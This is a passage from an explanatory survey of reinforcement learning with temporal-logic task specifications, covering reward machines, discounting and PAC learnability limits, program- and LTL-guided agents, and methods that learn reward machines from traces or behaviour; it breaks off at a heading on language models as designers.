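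Suppose there are two coffee machines. The robot reaches the nearer one with probability 0.95 and gets from there to the office with probability 0.5. For the farther machine, the two probabilities are 0.8 and 0.9. The overall chance of success is 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.475 with the nearer machine and 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 with the farther one, so DiRL would choose the farther one. However, the policy for each edge still aims only at its own subgoal, so, as with HRM, it may finish in a position that makes the next part harder.

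### When the reward and the formula disagree

The main objection to compiling formulas into rewards is that the policy with the highest return may not be the one most likely to satisfy the formula, usually because of discounting. Suppose a robot carrying coffee can take two routes to the office. The short one takes 2 steps, but the robot has a 0.1 probability of breaking a decoration along the way. The long one takes 10 steps but is safe, so it satisfies the formula with probability 1 instead of 0.9.

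With a reward of 1 for delivery and γ = 0.9, the short route is worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and the long one 0.9⁹ = 0.39, so the agent learns to take the risk. A higher discount factor reverses this, but how high it has to be depends on the environment:

| γ | Short route, 10% risk | Safe route, 10 steps | Safe route, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.39 | 0.00003 |
| 0.99 | 0.891 | 0.914 | 0.370 |
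| 0.999 | 0.899 | 0.991 | 0.906 |

If the safe route takes 10 steps, it has the higher expected return when γ is above about 0.987. If it takes 100 steps, γ must be above about 0.999. A smaller risk on the short route would raise both thresholds. The designer would need to know the environment's probabilities to choose γ correctly, and these are usually unknown.

Alechina and Logan suggest a penalty of minus infinity for breaking a decoration, which makes the agent choose the safe route. But if every route has some risk, every attempt has an expected return of minus infinity, so the agent does best by standing still.

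Alur and colleagues proved that no choice of rewards solves the problem in general, even for the simple formula F goal. Suppose a designer has fixed the rewards and a discount factor below 1, and the agent must choose between two doors. At first, door A leads straight to the goal and door B leads to a room with no exit, so the rewards must make A better by some margin. Then the environment changes slightly. Door A now fails once in a thousand times, and the room behind B has an exit to the goal that the agent finds with probability 0.001 at each step. Door B is now the better choice under the formula, because it eventually leads to the goal with probability 1. But with a reward of 1 at the goal and γ = 0.9, B is worth only about 0.009, while A is worth 0.999. For any other rewards and discount factor, one can make the changes small enough that A keeps its advantage.

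The proof covers rewards that depend on the whole history, so a larger reward machine would not help. It assumes that the designer chooses the rewards and discount factor without knowing the transition probabilities, and that the environment stays the same. For a known environment, a high enough discount factor can work.

Many people would also choose door A, since door B takes about 1,000 steps on average. LTL does not account for how long a task takes unless the formula includes a deadline. Where time matters, the discounted reward may be closer than the formula to what the designer wants.

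### Why no number of trials is always enough

An agent could also try to directly maximise the probability of satisfying the formula. Yang and colleagues asked whether it can do this with a probably approximately correct (PAC) guarantee. The designer chooses a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ, and the algorithm must have a probability of at least 1 − δ of finding a policy within ε of the best one. The number of samples it needs must grow at most polynomially with 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions.

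They proved that this is possible only for formulas that can always be decided within a fixed number of steps. For example, "a is true now and at the next step" qualifies, but F goal and G safe do not, because however many steps have passed, an agent that hasn't reached the goal might still reach it, and one that has stayed safe might still fail.

The proof compares two environments. In both, the agent starts in a state with two actions, and each action usually leaves it there. In the first environment, action 1 leads to the goal with probability p and action 2 leads to a dead end with probability p. In the second, the actions are swapped. Until the agent has left the starting state at least once, it can only guess which environment it is in. The number of samples N must therefore satisfy

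N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

For δ = 0.1, this is 161 samples if p = 0.01, about 16,000 if p = 0.0001 and about 1.6 million if p = 0.000001. The bound grows without limit as p shrinks, and the PAC definition does not allow the number of samples to depend on p. The result holds even if the agent can remember its whole history and test any action in any state at any time.

Yang and colleagues also tested several published algorithms. In one test, as they lowered p from 0.1 to 0.001, the number of samples needed for a 90% chance of finding a near-optimal policy rose steeply.

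Alur and colleagues independently proved a narrower result for safety and reachability formulas. They say the difficulty arises because a tiny change in the environment can completely change how good a policy is. If a robot has no chance of an accident, it satisfies G safe with probability 1. If it has a 1 in 10,000 chance at each step, the probability that it is still safe after 100,000 steps is about 0.00005, and this probability approaches 0 as the number of steps grows. Discounted returns don't change so abruptly, because they give little weight to the distant future.

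These theorems concern guarantees that hold in every environment. A PAC guarantee becomes possible if the designer knows, for example, that no possible transition has a probability below 0.01. The theorems also don't rule out an agent that eventually approaches the best policy, if nobody needs to know in advance how long that will take.

### Finite tasks, discounted logics and average rewards

The simplest way to avoid both problems is to set a maximum episode length and not discount. The expected return then equals the probability of success, which is 0.9 for one route to the office and 1 for the other. The limit also ensures that every formula is decided within a fixed number of steps, and Yang and colleagues used this kind of reduction to prove that such tasks are PAC-learnable. Using LTLf alone isn't enough, because both routes are finite and a discount factor of 0.9 still led to the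 wrong choice.

Another option is to put the discounting into the logic. In 2017, Littman and other researchers proposed geometric LTL, in which each temporal operator has a random time limit. "Eventually reach the goal" then means reaching it within that limit. This makes the preference for speed explicit, but it changes the task. Yang and colleagues left open whether agents can learn such objectives with a PAC guarantee.

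Other methods keep the original formula and approach it as a limit. One uses two discount factors, with the lower one applying in accepting states, and preserves the best policy if both are close enough to 1. How close they must be again depends on the unknown probabilities. Shao (2025), in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, calls existing methods with optimality guarantees impractical because of this dependence and because they need too much experience. Shao's method adds imagined experience, much as CRM does, and improved sample efficiency on small problems, including a frozen lake and an office grid.

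For tasks that never end, a designer can replace the discounted return with the average reward per step, which gives the distant future full weight. Alur and colleagues showed that this works for reachability and safety, but that no single reward machine that reads only event labels works in every environment for G F charger (visit the charger infinitely often). A robot that visits the charger every 1,000 steps satisfies this formula just as well as one that visits every second step, but if each visit earns 1, their average rewards are 0.001 and 0.5. An agent would therefore prefer a 90% chance of frequent visits and a 10% chance of none, which averages 0.45, to rare visits that are certain to happen, even though only the rare visits are sure to satisfy the formula.

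*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) solves this with a reward machine that also reads the environment's states and the agent's actions. The machine identifies regions where the agent can satisfy the formula by staying forever and taking one fixed action in each state. The agent gets a reward of 1 for every step in such a region, as long as it keeps to those actions. The robot that visits its charger every 1,000 steps then gets 1 on every step, so visiting more often has no advantage. Any policy that maximizes the average reward is also a best policy for the formula.

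The machine doesn't need the transition probabilities because it records every transition the agent has made and updates the regions to match, but keeping this record makes it enormous. With 108 cells, four automaton states and four moves, there are 1,728 transitions to record even if each move has only one possible result, which gives up to 2¹⁷²⁸ combinations of recorded transitions. If the designer knows which transitions are possible, though not how likely they are, the machine can be about as small as the formula's automaton.

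The paper also gives the first proof that an agent can learn optimal policies for average rewards in any finite environment. The agent solves a series of discounted problems, with γ = 1 − 1/k and a tolerance of 1/k in round k. After some round, nearly every solution is optimal, and eventually all of them are. Nobody can tell when this has happened, so the result doesn't contradict the PAC theorems.

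### Formulas with numbers and degrees

The propositions in LTLf are only true or false, so somebody has to write a detector for each. Olivieri and colleagues use a first-order version in which the formula itself can contain arithmetic and data. A warehouse robot might have to satisfy

(x − x₀)² + (y − y₀)² < r² ∧ item = "H123" ∧ weight < 10

which means that it is within distance r of a shelf and has the right item, with a weight below 10. A general-purpose solver evaluates the condition, so a designer can change the shelf or the item without writing new detection code. The full logic can also compare a variable with its own value at the next step, but such features can make formulas undecidable. Olivieri and colleagues therefore use a restricted version that compilers can still turn into ordinary automata. The robot still needs a reliable way to measure its position and identify the item.

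*Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (Adalat and Belardinelli, 2025) replaces true and false with degrees between 0 and 1. "And" takes the lower of two values, "not a" is 1 minus the value of a, F takes the highest value over time and G takes the lowest. If "near the coffee" has the values 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 on three steps, F "near the coffee" is 0.9. The agent gets this value as a reward during the episode, so it receives feedback long before it completes the task. The size of the machine that calculates the rewards grows only linearly with the length of the formula.

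In the experiments, agents trained with these graded rewards completed tasks at least as well as agents trained with true-or-false rewards. In some environments they did better and training converged sooner, and in some cases they also outperformed agents trained with hand-written rewards.

The reward depends on the highest and lowest values so far, so the agent should observe these too, although the paper's formal definition of the combined state leaves them out. Grading also changes which policy is best. A policy that always satisfies a formula to degree 0.6 scores higher than one that satisfies it fully half the time and not at all otherwise, because the second policy averages only 0.5. But the second policy is better if the task is worthless unless the agent finishes it.

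## Giving the agent a program to follow as an instruction

A robot that has learned the coffee errand from a formula or a reward machine must train again before it can follow a different formula, because its Q-values are specific to the states of one machine. Some researchers instead train a single policy that takes both the task description and the state of the environment as input. If training covers enough tasks, the agent can carry out a new one the first time it receives the description, an ability called zero-shot generalisation.

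The task description can be a program. The agent trains on many such programs and learns to carry out the pieces they have in common, whereas with a HAM or ALisp, an expert writes one program and the agent learns to fill its gaps.

### Lists of named subtasks

The simplest description is a list of names, which Andreas, Klein and Levine (2016) call a policy sketch in *Modular Multitask Reinforcement Learning with Policy Sketches*. In their crafting game, a grid much like the craft world, the sketch for making planks is "get wood, use toolshed" and the sketch for sticks is "get wood, use workbench". Nobody tells the agent what these names mean. It receives a reward only for finishing the whole task, and no signal when it has collected wood.

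Each name has its own small neural network, a subpolicy, which chooses among the ordinary actions and an extra one, STOP. When the "get wood" subpolicy chooses STOP, the next subpolicy in the sketch takes over. A subpolicy is therefore an option that can start anywhere and learns when to end.

The names get their meaning because several tasks share them. If planks were the only task, the first network could learn to do the whole job and the second could learn nothing. But that first network also starts the work on sticks, beds and axes, and collecting wood helps with all of these.

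Policy-gradient methods with a critic, known as actor-critic methods, usually have only one. That works badly here, because the same state can be worth very different amounts in different tasks. Suppose that from a certain position the agent usually earns 0.8 when making planks and 0.2 when fetching a gem. An episode that earns 0.5 on the gem task went much better than usual, so its actions should become more likely. A single critic that averaged the two tasks would estimate 0.5, and the agent would learn nothing from the episode. Andreas and colleagues therefore gave each task its own critic c, and updated whichever subpolicy was running:

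θ ← θ + α (q − c(s)) ∇ log π(a | s)

Here θ is the subpolicy's weights, q is the return that followed state s, and the last term is the direction of change in θ that makes action a more likely. Agents whose critic gave one constant estimate reached less than half the performance after 3 million episodes.

The method is on-policy. The agent starts with short sketches and moves on to longer ones once it averages at least 0.8 of the maximum reward on every current task. Within each stage, it practises most on the tasks where it performs worst.

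On the ten crafting tasks, the agent completed 89% of its attempts. An agent with a separate policy for each task completed 44%, and one with a single network that read the whole sketch completed 49%. A neural-network version of a HAM, which learned Q-values off-policy, also did considerably worse. In another test, the agent trained on eight of the tasks and then received sketches for the other two, making a bed and making an axe. It completed 77% of its attempts at these two without further training, compared with 1% for the single network.

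The axe is an easier test than it sounds, because its sketch, "get wood, use workbench, get iron, use toolshed", is also the start of the sketch for fetching a gem, a task that stayed in the training set. No training task has a sketch that begins with the bed sketch. The agent also did well without a sketch, reaching 76% on the two new tasks when it had to find out by trial and error which subpolicies to run.

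### A language with branches and loops

A sketch is a fixed sequence, so it can't express "if there is a river, build a bridge". *Program Guided Agent* (Sun, Wu and Lim, 2020) replaces the sketch with a program written in a small language. The language's subtasks are mining a material, going to a place, putting something down, building a bridge and selling an item. Its conditions check what the agent carries, what remains on the map and whether the map has a feature such as a river. Programs combine these with if, else, while and a loop that repeats a set number of times.

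Three components carry out a program. The first is an interpreter, which is ordinary code that isn't trained. It turns the program into a tree, where the indented lines below each condition are that condition's branches, and works through the tree from the top.

When the interpreter reaches a condition, it calls a perception module, a neural network that takes the condition and the current map and outputs true or false. Sun and colleagues trained this network beforehand by supervised learning on random maps labelled with the correct answers.

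When the interpreter reaches a subtask, it passes the subtask to the policy as ten numbers. Five encode the kind of subtask, three the material, and two the coordinates, so "place iron at (3, 5)" becomes (0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 3, 5). The policy network uses these numbers to scale and shift its internal features of the map, which lets it suppress features irrelevant to the current subtask. This network completed 94.0% of new programs, compared with 88.6% for a version that appended the subtask to the features instead.

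The policy learns by advantage actor-critic (A2C), an on-policy policy-gradient method, and gets a reward of 1 only when the agent completes the whole program. The interpreter must also detect when each subtask is over, and *ProTo* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2021) lists the hand-written rules for this. For example, mining ends when the agent has chosen the "mine" action and obtained the item. Program Guided Agent therefore needs more supervision than a sketch does, for perception and for detecting the ends of subtasks.

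Consider this short program, where env[Gold] is the gold left on the map and agent[Gold] is the gold the agent carries:

```
if is_there[River]:
    mine(Wood)
    build_bridge()
while env[Gold] > 0:
    mine(Gold)
if agent[Gold] > 1:
    sell(Gold)
```

Suppose the map has a river and two pieces of gold, and the agent starts with nothing.

| Line | Component | Result |
|---|---|---|
| is_there[River] | perception | true |
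| mine(Wood) | policy | the agent walks to a tree and takes wood |
| build_bridge() | policy | the agent walks to the river and uses the wood |
| env[Gold] > 0 | perception | true, two left |
| mine(Gold) | policy | the agent takes the first piece |
| env[Gold] > 0 | perception | true, one left |
| mine(Gold) | policy | the agent takes the second piece |
| env[Gold] > 0 | perception | false, so the loop ends |
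| agent[Gold] > 1 | perception | true |
| sell(Gold) | policy | the agent walks to a merchant and sells |

On a map without a river, the same program would skip the bridge. The policy receives only the current subtask, so a longer program does not, in principle, make its job harder. However, each condition the perception module has to check is another chance for an error. If the module were right 99% of the time and its errors were independent, it would get all five answers right in about 95% of runs.

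### Longer programs and ordinary English

Sun and colleagues trained the agent on 4,000 random programs, which averaged about five lines. They tested it on 500 new programs of similar difficulty and 500 that were about twice as long and had more branches. They also had people translate every program into English, and trained several neural networks to read either the programs or the translations without an interpreter.

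| Instruction | Model | Similar programs | Longer programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | Program Guided Agent | 94.0% | 91.8% |
| Program | LSTM (a recurrent network) | 56.7% | 38.8% |
| Program | Tree-structured network | 50.1% | 42.2% |
| Program | Transformer | 49.4% | 40.9% |
| English | LSTM | 54.9% | 32.4% |
| English | Transformer | 52.5% | 38.2% |

Translating a program into English can make it ambiguous. One translator wrote that if the agent has more than 3 iron it should mine wood, and that if there is gold it should place iron at (3, 7). A reader can't tell whether the second rule applies only when the first condition is true, but the program's indentation shows whether it does.

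But this ambiguity explains little of the difference in the table. On the similar set, the same LSTM did only slightly better with programs than with English, and the transformer did slightly worse with programs. Most of Program Guided Agent's advantage must come from its interpreter and the hand-written rules for ending subtasks, because with them the agent doesn't have to learn where it is in the program. The other models even received the correct answer to every condition at every step, including during the tests. They were also small networks that learned from the final reward, so their scores are weak evidence of how well a modern language model would follow English instructions.

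ProTo, the program-guided transformer, replaces the separate perception and policy networks with a single network but keeps the hand-written rules for moving through the program and ending subtasks. At each time step, the network combines the words of the program, the result of the previous instruction and the contents of the map, then outputs either a true-or-false answer or an action. An attention mask, which blocks some connections in the network, stops it from using instructions that don't matter at that step.

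When trained with A2C and rewarded only for completing a whole program, ProTo completed 97.3% of new programs and Program Guided Agent completed 94.2%. The gap was wider on programs of more than 80 symbols, where ProTo completed 91.2%, Program Guided Agent 86.1% and a plain transformer 41.2%. Zhao and colleagues also trained ProTo and Program Guided Agent to match step-by-step solutions from a hand-coded planner, which raised all of their scores. With this extra supervision, Program Guided Agent completed 92.1% of the longest programs, slightly more than ProTo did with the reward alone.

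In separate work on questions about photographs, the same researchers used a small transformer to translate English questions into programs, with 98.1% accuracy. Those questions were computer-generated and therefore very regular, but the result suggests that people could write instructions in English and the agent could still use the interpreter.

### Writing the program when part of the map is hidden

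Writing a program for each new task is harder when the agent can't see the whole map, because the program has to cover every possibility. In *Program Synthesis Guided Reinforcement Learning for Partially Observed Environments* (2021), Yang, Inala and colleagues had the agent write its own program from a stated goal, such as "have at least one gem". They call the method model predictive program synthesis.

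The user describes each available subtask once, as a logical condition on the situation before and after it. For "get wood", the agent must end in a part of the map that it can reach, with one more piece of wood in its inventory and one fewer on the ground there. The agent then repeats a cycle:

1. A generative model, which Yang and colleagues call the hallucinator, guesses several complete maps that fit what the agent has seen.
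2. A logical solver looks for the program that would achieve the goal on as many of these maps as possible, trying short programs first.
3. The agent follows the program for a fixed number of steps, 20 in the crafting experiments. If it hasn't reached the goal by then, it guesses and plans again.

In one example, the agent needs a gem and sees only the cells within two steps of it. Its first guesses about the rest of the map all place a gem within reach, so the program is "get gem". After 20 steps it has found none, and its new guesses place the gem behind a wall of stone. The second program is "get wood, use workbench, get iron, use factory, use axe, get gem", and it works. Following the wrong first program shows the agent more of the map, so it doesn't need an explicit instruction to explore.

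An actor-critic method trains the subtask policies. The user's logical conditions determine when each subtask ends, and the agent gets a reward for completing each subtask and for reaching the goal. The hallucinator learns from 20,000 pairs of partial and complete maps. All of this training happens before the tests, and it also uses programs that the solver generated from the complete map.

On new crafting maps, the agent reached its goal 70% of the time. It would have reached 76% with a correct program from the start, and networks without a program reached 22% or 23%. The agent's success depended partly on how well it guessed what was in the hidden areas. Its success rate was 48% when it filled them in at random and 42% when it always assumed the most convenient map.

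The benefit was smaller in a second environment, where the agent opens a chain of coloured locks to reach a white box. The agent scored 90% there, and an ordinary network scored 85%. The tasks in that environment involved at most four boxes on the way to the goal, so a program could help less.

### Looking beyond the next subtask

Like an option in HRM, a policy that receives one subtask at a time can make a choice that ruins the next subtask. *LTL2Action* (Vaezipoor, Li and colleagues, 2021) calls this behaviour myopic and gives an example with two rooms whose doors lock behind the agent. Each room has a blue square, but one also has a red square and the other a green one. The task is either "blue, then red" or "blue, then green", with equal probability. An agent given only the first subtask will pick the wrong room half the time, while one given the whole task can always pick the right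 room.

LTL2Action, a system by Vaezipoor and colleagues, gives the policy the whole LTL formula. After each step, it uses event detectors to rewrite the formula by progression, so F(blue ∧ F red) becomes F red once the agent reaches blue. The agent gets a reward of 1 if the formula becomes true and −1 if it becomes false. They proved that a policy given only the current state and the rewritten formula can do as well as one given the entire history.

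A neural network needs the formula as numbers, so LTL2Action encodes it with a graph neural network that follows the formula's structure. In F(blue ∧ F red), the outer F is at the top and ∧ is below it. Below ∧ are "blue" and the inner F, and "red" is below the inner F. Each symbol starts as a vector, which is repeatedly combined with the vectors of the symbols below it. After enough rounds, the vector at the top represents the whole formula, and the policy takes it as input. Training the graph network first in an artificial environment, where one action makes any chosen proposition true, made later learning faster.

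The agents learned with PPO on a 7-by-7 grid of letters. One family of tasks, in which the agent has to visit letters in several partly ordered sequences, contains more than 5 × 10³⁹ formulas, so the agent almost never saw the same one twice. The researchers trained the agents on sequences of at most 5 letters, then tested them on sequences of up to 15. The graph network with practice earned an average reward of 0.98, while a recurrent network that read the same rewritten formulas as strings of symbols fell to 0.29.

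A myopic agent still scored 0.94. On an open grid, myopia mainly slowed the agent down, though the locked doors make it look disastrous. On tasks like those in training, both agents succeeded every time, with discounted returns of 0.48 for the graph network and 0.40 for the myopic agent. At the discount factor of 0.94, that means finishing in about 12 and 15 steps. The difference was larger when some letters were forbidden and the sequences were twice as long as in training, where the graph network scored 0.99 and the myopic agent 0.71. Both did much worse, at 0.64 and 0.58, when such tasks had three parallel parts instead of at most two.

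### Following paths through an automaton

LTL2Action has to learn from experience what operators such as "until" mean, which *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* (2025) describes as its main drawback. It also gets no useful reward from tasks that never end, such as visiting the charger again and again. *DeepLTL* (Jackermeier and Abate, 2024) avoids both problems by translating the formula into a Büchi automaton, a finite-state machine that accepts an infinite sequence if it can pass through an accepting state infinitely often.

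DeepLTL searches the automaton for every path that reaches an accepting state and can keep returning to one. It turns each path into a list of events to reach and events to avoid. For the coffee errand, the list begins with "reach coffee, avoid decorations", then "reach the office, avoid decorations". The policy takes the whole list as input, so it can prepare for later stages.

The agent trains with PPO on random lists, without any formulas. It gets a reward of 1 for completing a list and −1 for triggering an event it should avoid. The lists grow longer as it improves. The event detectors are the only supervision the subtasks need.

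When a new formula arrives, DeepLTL builds the automaton and uses the learned critic to choose among the lists. Suppose the task is to reach either a green or a yellow region without touching blue. If blue regions surround the green one, the critic might estimate 0.4 for the green list and 0.7 for the yellow one, so the agent would head for yellow. DeepLTL chooses again whenever the automaton changes state. Because the critic discounts every time step, speed can again outweigh a small risk. Jackermeier and Abate accept this because they consider speed important in practice.

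They compared DeepLTL with LTL2Action and with GCRL-LTL, a 2023 method by Qiu and colleagues that learns a policy for each proposition and plans a route through the automaton. All three used PPO and trained for 15 million steps in each environment. These are the averages over the complex finite tasks:

| Environment | LTL2Action | GCRL-LTL | DeepLTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter grid, 5 tasks | 62%, 30 steps | 94%, 17 steps | 99%, 10 steps |
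| Robot among coloured zones, 6 tasks | 62%, 334 steps | 87%, 347 steps | 93%, 227 steps |
| Overlapping regions, 5 tasks | 59% | 58% | 97% |

In the first two environments, the myopic GCRL-LTL succeeded almost as often as DeepLTL but took over 50% longer. On one endless task in the letter grid, DeepLTL completed about 18 rounds per episode and GCRL-LTL about 7.

A list of events can get long when many propositions can be true at once. With ten propositions, the condition "coffee and no decoration" covers 2⁸ = 256 combinations, because each of the other eight can be true or false. DeepLTL takes a set of such combinations as input. *Zero-Shot Instruction Following* replaces the set with a short logical formula for each transition. Yalcinkaya and colleagues (2024) instead used a graph neural network to turn a whole deterministic automaton into a vector for the policy.

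*Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions* (Abate, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2026) uses a newer translation from LTL to automata, in which every state carries a structured description of its meaning. The policy takes its input from these descriptions, much as other recent systems use ordinary-language descriptions of machine states. The software builds the automaton only as the agent needs it, which matters because a complete automaton can be enormous. The method handles all of LTL and succeeded on complex formulas where earlier methods failed.

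Most of these systems learn on-policy, but *Generalizing LTL Instructions via Future Dependent Options* (2022) trains an option for each proposition from a replay buffer. Each option also receives the subgoals that come after it, so the agent can enter the right room in the locked-door example while still learning its skills separately. An event detector determines when to switch to the next option. According to Jackermeier and Abate, the method can't handle formulas that join conditions with "and", or tasks that never end.

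Researchers still disagree about how much of the task the policy should see. *One Subgoal at a Time* (2025) returns to completing single subgoals from the automaton, and its agents generalised substantially better to complex new formulas than earlier methods did. The paper attributes the difficulty mainly to the many possible combinations of propositions rather than the structure of the formula, so it simplifies the agent's observations. No myopic policy can be optimal in the locked-door example, and that is still true. But a simpler input can be easier to learn from, which may matter more than planning ahead in environments where few choices are irreversible.

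### New programs, but mostly the same words

Nearly all of these tests combine familiar subtasks or events in new ways. A new program can also contain an instruction that the agent never saw in training, and Zhao and colleagues tested this by removing one instruction at a time from ProTo's training programs. ProTo then completed 59% of the programs that used the missing instruction when it was "mine gold", 66% when it was the question about rivers and 77% when it was a question about the agent's silver, all far below its usual 97%. A planner that acted at random whenever it reached the missing instruction completed only 11%, so ProTo had clearly learned something about "mine gold" from other instructions that mention mining or gold.

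The same planner completed 44% and 46% for the two questions. A random answer to a yes-or-no question is often right, so these results are weaker evidence that ProTo understood the new words.

LTL2Action normally gives each proposition an arbitrary code, so the agent can't infer anything about a new proposition from its code. In preliminary experiments, Vaezipoor and colleagues described propositions by their features instead, and the agent could carry out some tasks involving objects it had never seen.

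## Learning the automaton or having a language model write it

Nearly all the methods so far depend on a person who knows how the task is structured and can write it down. *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Gavran and colleagues, 2019) calls this assumption unrealistic in many practical situations. One example is a car that must stop for exactly one time unit at each intersection on an ordinary road, and must not stop at all on a priority road. The rule is easy to state, but the reward machine has to track the type of road and whether the car has already stopped. Some researchers have therefore tried to have the agent learn the machine from experience, and others now ask a language model to write it.

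### Finding the smallest machine that fits

Xu and colleagues call their algorithm JIRP, short for joint inference of reward machines and policies. The agent can detect events and receives rewards, but has no reward machine. It starts with a guessed machine and trains with QRM as if the guess were correct. After each episode it has a trace of the events and rewards in order. If the guessed machine would have given different rewards, the agent stores the trace, and a solver searches for the smallest machine that fits all the stored traces.

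Take the coffee errand without decorations, and suppose the first guess is a one-state machine that never gives a reward. The agent then collects three traces:

| Trace | Events | Rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | coffee, nothing, office | 0, 0, 1 |
| 2 | nothing, office | 0, 0 |
| 3 | coffee, nothing, nothing, office | 0, 0, 0, 1 |

Trace 1 contradicts the guess. The smallest machine that fits it still has one state, and gives a reward of 1 for every visit to the office. Trace 2 contradicts that machine. A single state can't give both 1 and 0 for the same event, so the solver tries two states. Coffee must now move the machine from u₀ to u₁, because otherwise it would be in the same state on reaching the office in both traces. This leaves two possibilities:

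| | Machine A | Machine B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing happens | stays in the same state | switches to the other state |
| Office in u₀ | 0 | 1 |
| Office in u₁ | 1 | 0 |

Machine A is the right one, but B fits the first two traces equally well. If the solver chooses B, trace 3 reveals the mistake, because B would go from u₀ to u₁, back to u₀ and again to u₁, and then give 0 at the office instead of 1. Only A fits all three traces. The traces still don't determine some details, such as whether the machine should change state when the robot visits the office without coffee. The solver fills these in arbitrarily and keeps its choices until another trace contradicts them.

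Finding the smallest machine is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. One approach is to write a logical formula that can be made true exactly when some machine with k states fits the traces. A general-purpose solver tries k = 1, then 2, and so on until a machine fits. This is too slow for large problems, and Xu and colleagues used a faster method in their experiments. It starts with a separate state for every beginning of a trace, which makes eight states for the three traces above, and merges states as long as the result still fits the traces. The final machine may not be the smallest.

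With the exact solver, JIRP converges to an optimal policy if episodes are long enough for the agent to see every difference between the guessed machine and the true one. The proof requires episodes of 2^(|S|+1) × (|U|+1) − 1 steps, where |S| and |U| are the numbers of environment and machine states. That is about 2 × 10³³ steps for the 108-cell office and a two-state machine. The experiments used the faster solver and episodes of 100 to 1,000 steps, so the guarantee did not apply to them.

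JIRP nevertheless reached optimal policies in all three test environments, over ten runs in each. In the driving task it needed fewer than 100,000 steps, while a hierarchical method and ordinary Q-learning with a record of which events had occurred still earned almost nothing after two million. In the office, JIRP needed 150,000 steps, while the other two methods had reached only 60% of the best reward after 200,000. On a Minecraft-like map, JIRP needed 400,000 steps, and the others were at 50% of the best reward after 600,000.

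The machine that JIRP found for the driving task differed from the one the researchers had written. The two gave the same rewards for every sequence of events that could occur on that map, but they might give different rewards on a map with other kinds of intersections.

### Learning from how episodes end

JIRP needs the reward after every step. ISA, the method in *Induction and Exploitation of Subgoal Automata for Reinforcement Learning* (Furelos-Blanco, Law and colleagues, 2020), needs only the events and how each episode ended. The learned automaton must accept traces from episodes where the agent reached the goal, reject those where it reached a dead end, such as a broken decoration, and do neither with those where it ran out of time.

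The unfinished episodes are useful because they exclude automata that accept too early. If the agent had only successful traces of the coffee errand, an automaton that accepted as soon as the robot found coffee would fit all of them. An episode in which the robot gets coffee and then runs out of time rules out that automaton.

ISA labels each transition with a logical condition. For the coffee errand, one automaton with the fewest possible states moves from u₀ to u₁ on "coffee and not office", and from u₀ straight to success on "coffee and office", in case both are in the same cell. The "not" conditions ensure that two transitions never apply at once. A logic-programming system called ILASP searches for these conditions, and ISA adds a state only when no smaller automaton fits. ISA also avoids rechecking the same automaton with its states numbered differently, since four intermediate states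 alone can be numbered in 24 ways.

In gridworlds and in an environment with continuous states, agents with learned automata eventually earned about as much reward as agents with hand-written ones. Furelos-Blanco, Law and colleagues had also used learned automata for reward shaping and for transfer between tasks in an earlier paper, *Induction of Subgoal Automata for Reinforcement Learning* (2019), and both sped up learning. ISA's automata distinguish only success from failure, whereas JIRP can learn a machine with several different rewards.

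Both methods also need reliable event detectors, although *Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies* (2022) extends JIRP to agents that are uncertain about which events occurred.

### Machines that remember what the agent can't see

The smallest machine that explains the rewards is not always useful. *Learning Reward Machines for Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* (Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with three rooms joined by a hallway. When the agent presses a button in one room, a cookie appears at random in one of the other two. The agent sees only the room it is in, and gets a reward of 1 for eating the cookie. A machine with one state explains the rewards perfectly by giving 1 whenever the event "ate a cookie" occurs, but it doesn't help the agent remember which room it has already checked.

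A machine with four states can distinguish between no cookie, a cookie in an unknown room, a cookie in the red room and a cookie in the blue room. Toro Icarte and colleagues call such a machine perfect, meaning that the current observation, machine state and action predict the next observation and reward as well as the agent's whole history would. They proved that an optimal policy for a perfect machine is also optimal for the original problem.

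Testing every machine's predictions on images would take a lot of computation, so the method checks only which events can follow which. For each machine state u and set of current events l, it collects everything that came next in the recorded traces into a set N(u, l). It then looks for the machine with the lowest sum of log |N(u, l)| over all recorded steps. From the hallway, a one-state machine has to allow for six possibilities: staying in the hallway, entering the button room, and entering the red or the blue room with or without a cookie there. If the machine state shows that the cookie is in the red room, only four remain, and the step adds log 4 = 1.39 to the sum instead of log 6 = 1.79.

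The search starts with a random machine, tries every machine that differs from it by one transition, and keeps the best one it hasn't used before. The agent runs the first search after collecting 200,000 steps of random behaviour, and searches again whenever it observes something that the current machine rules out. With a million recorded steps, the search took less than two and a half minutes on 62 parallel processes.

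On the cookie task and two similar ones, the agents with learned machines did far better than PPO and two other methods with recurrent networks, which made little progress. The agents with learned machines came close to the optimum on two of the three tasks. The comparison favoured the recurrent networks, because it used their best result at each point but the median of 30 runs for the learned machines.

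The method can miss changes that affect only probabilities. In one example, a strong force usually pulls the agent down when it tries to move up, and a button turns the force off. Every sequence of events is possible whether the force is on or off, so nothing leads the search to add a state for it, even though the best policy is to press the button first.

### Working backwards from behaviour

None of these methods work for an observer who can watch an expert but doesn't know what earns a reward. *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2025) shows how to infer the machine from behaviour alone. If an expert acts differently in the same place after two different histories, those histories must have led to different machine states. For example, if a robot at (4, 6) moves left when it has no coffee and down when it has some, its machine must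 distinguish the two cases. A solver finds the smallest machine that puts the two histories in every such pair in different states, and a standard method then finds rewards that would make the behaviour optimal.

Shehab and colleagues proved that histories of length |S| × u² are always enough, where u is the largest number of states the machine could have. For a patrol on a 16-cell grid with a four-state machine, that bound is 256 events, but in practice histories of six events were enough. The solver found six machines, identical except for the names of their states.

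Behaviour does not always reveal the rewards. In another test, a robot had to stack blocks in two arrangements, a and then b, without passing through a third. After succeeding, it earned 1 at every step. If it failed, it earned 0.2 once and nothing more. After either outcome, its actions no longer affected its reward, so it acted at random, and an observer could not tell success from failure. More than 1,000 reward machines with up to four states fitted its behaviour. The method also assumes that the observer knows the expert's exact action probabilities after every history, which a limited number of demonstrations can only approximate.

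### A language model as the designer

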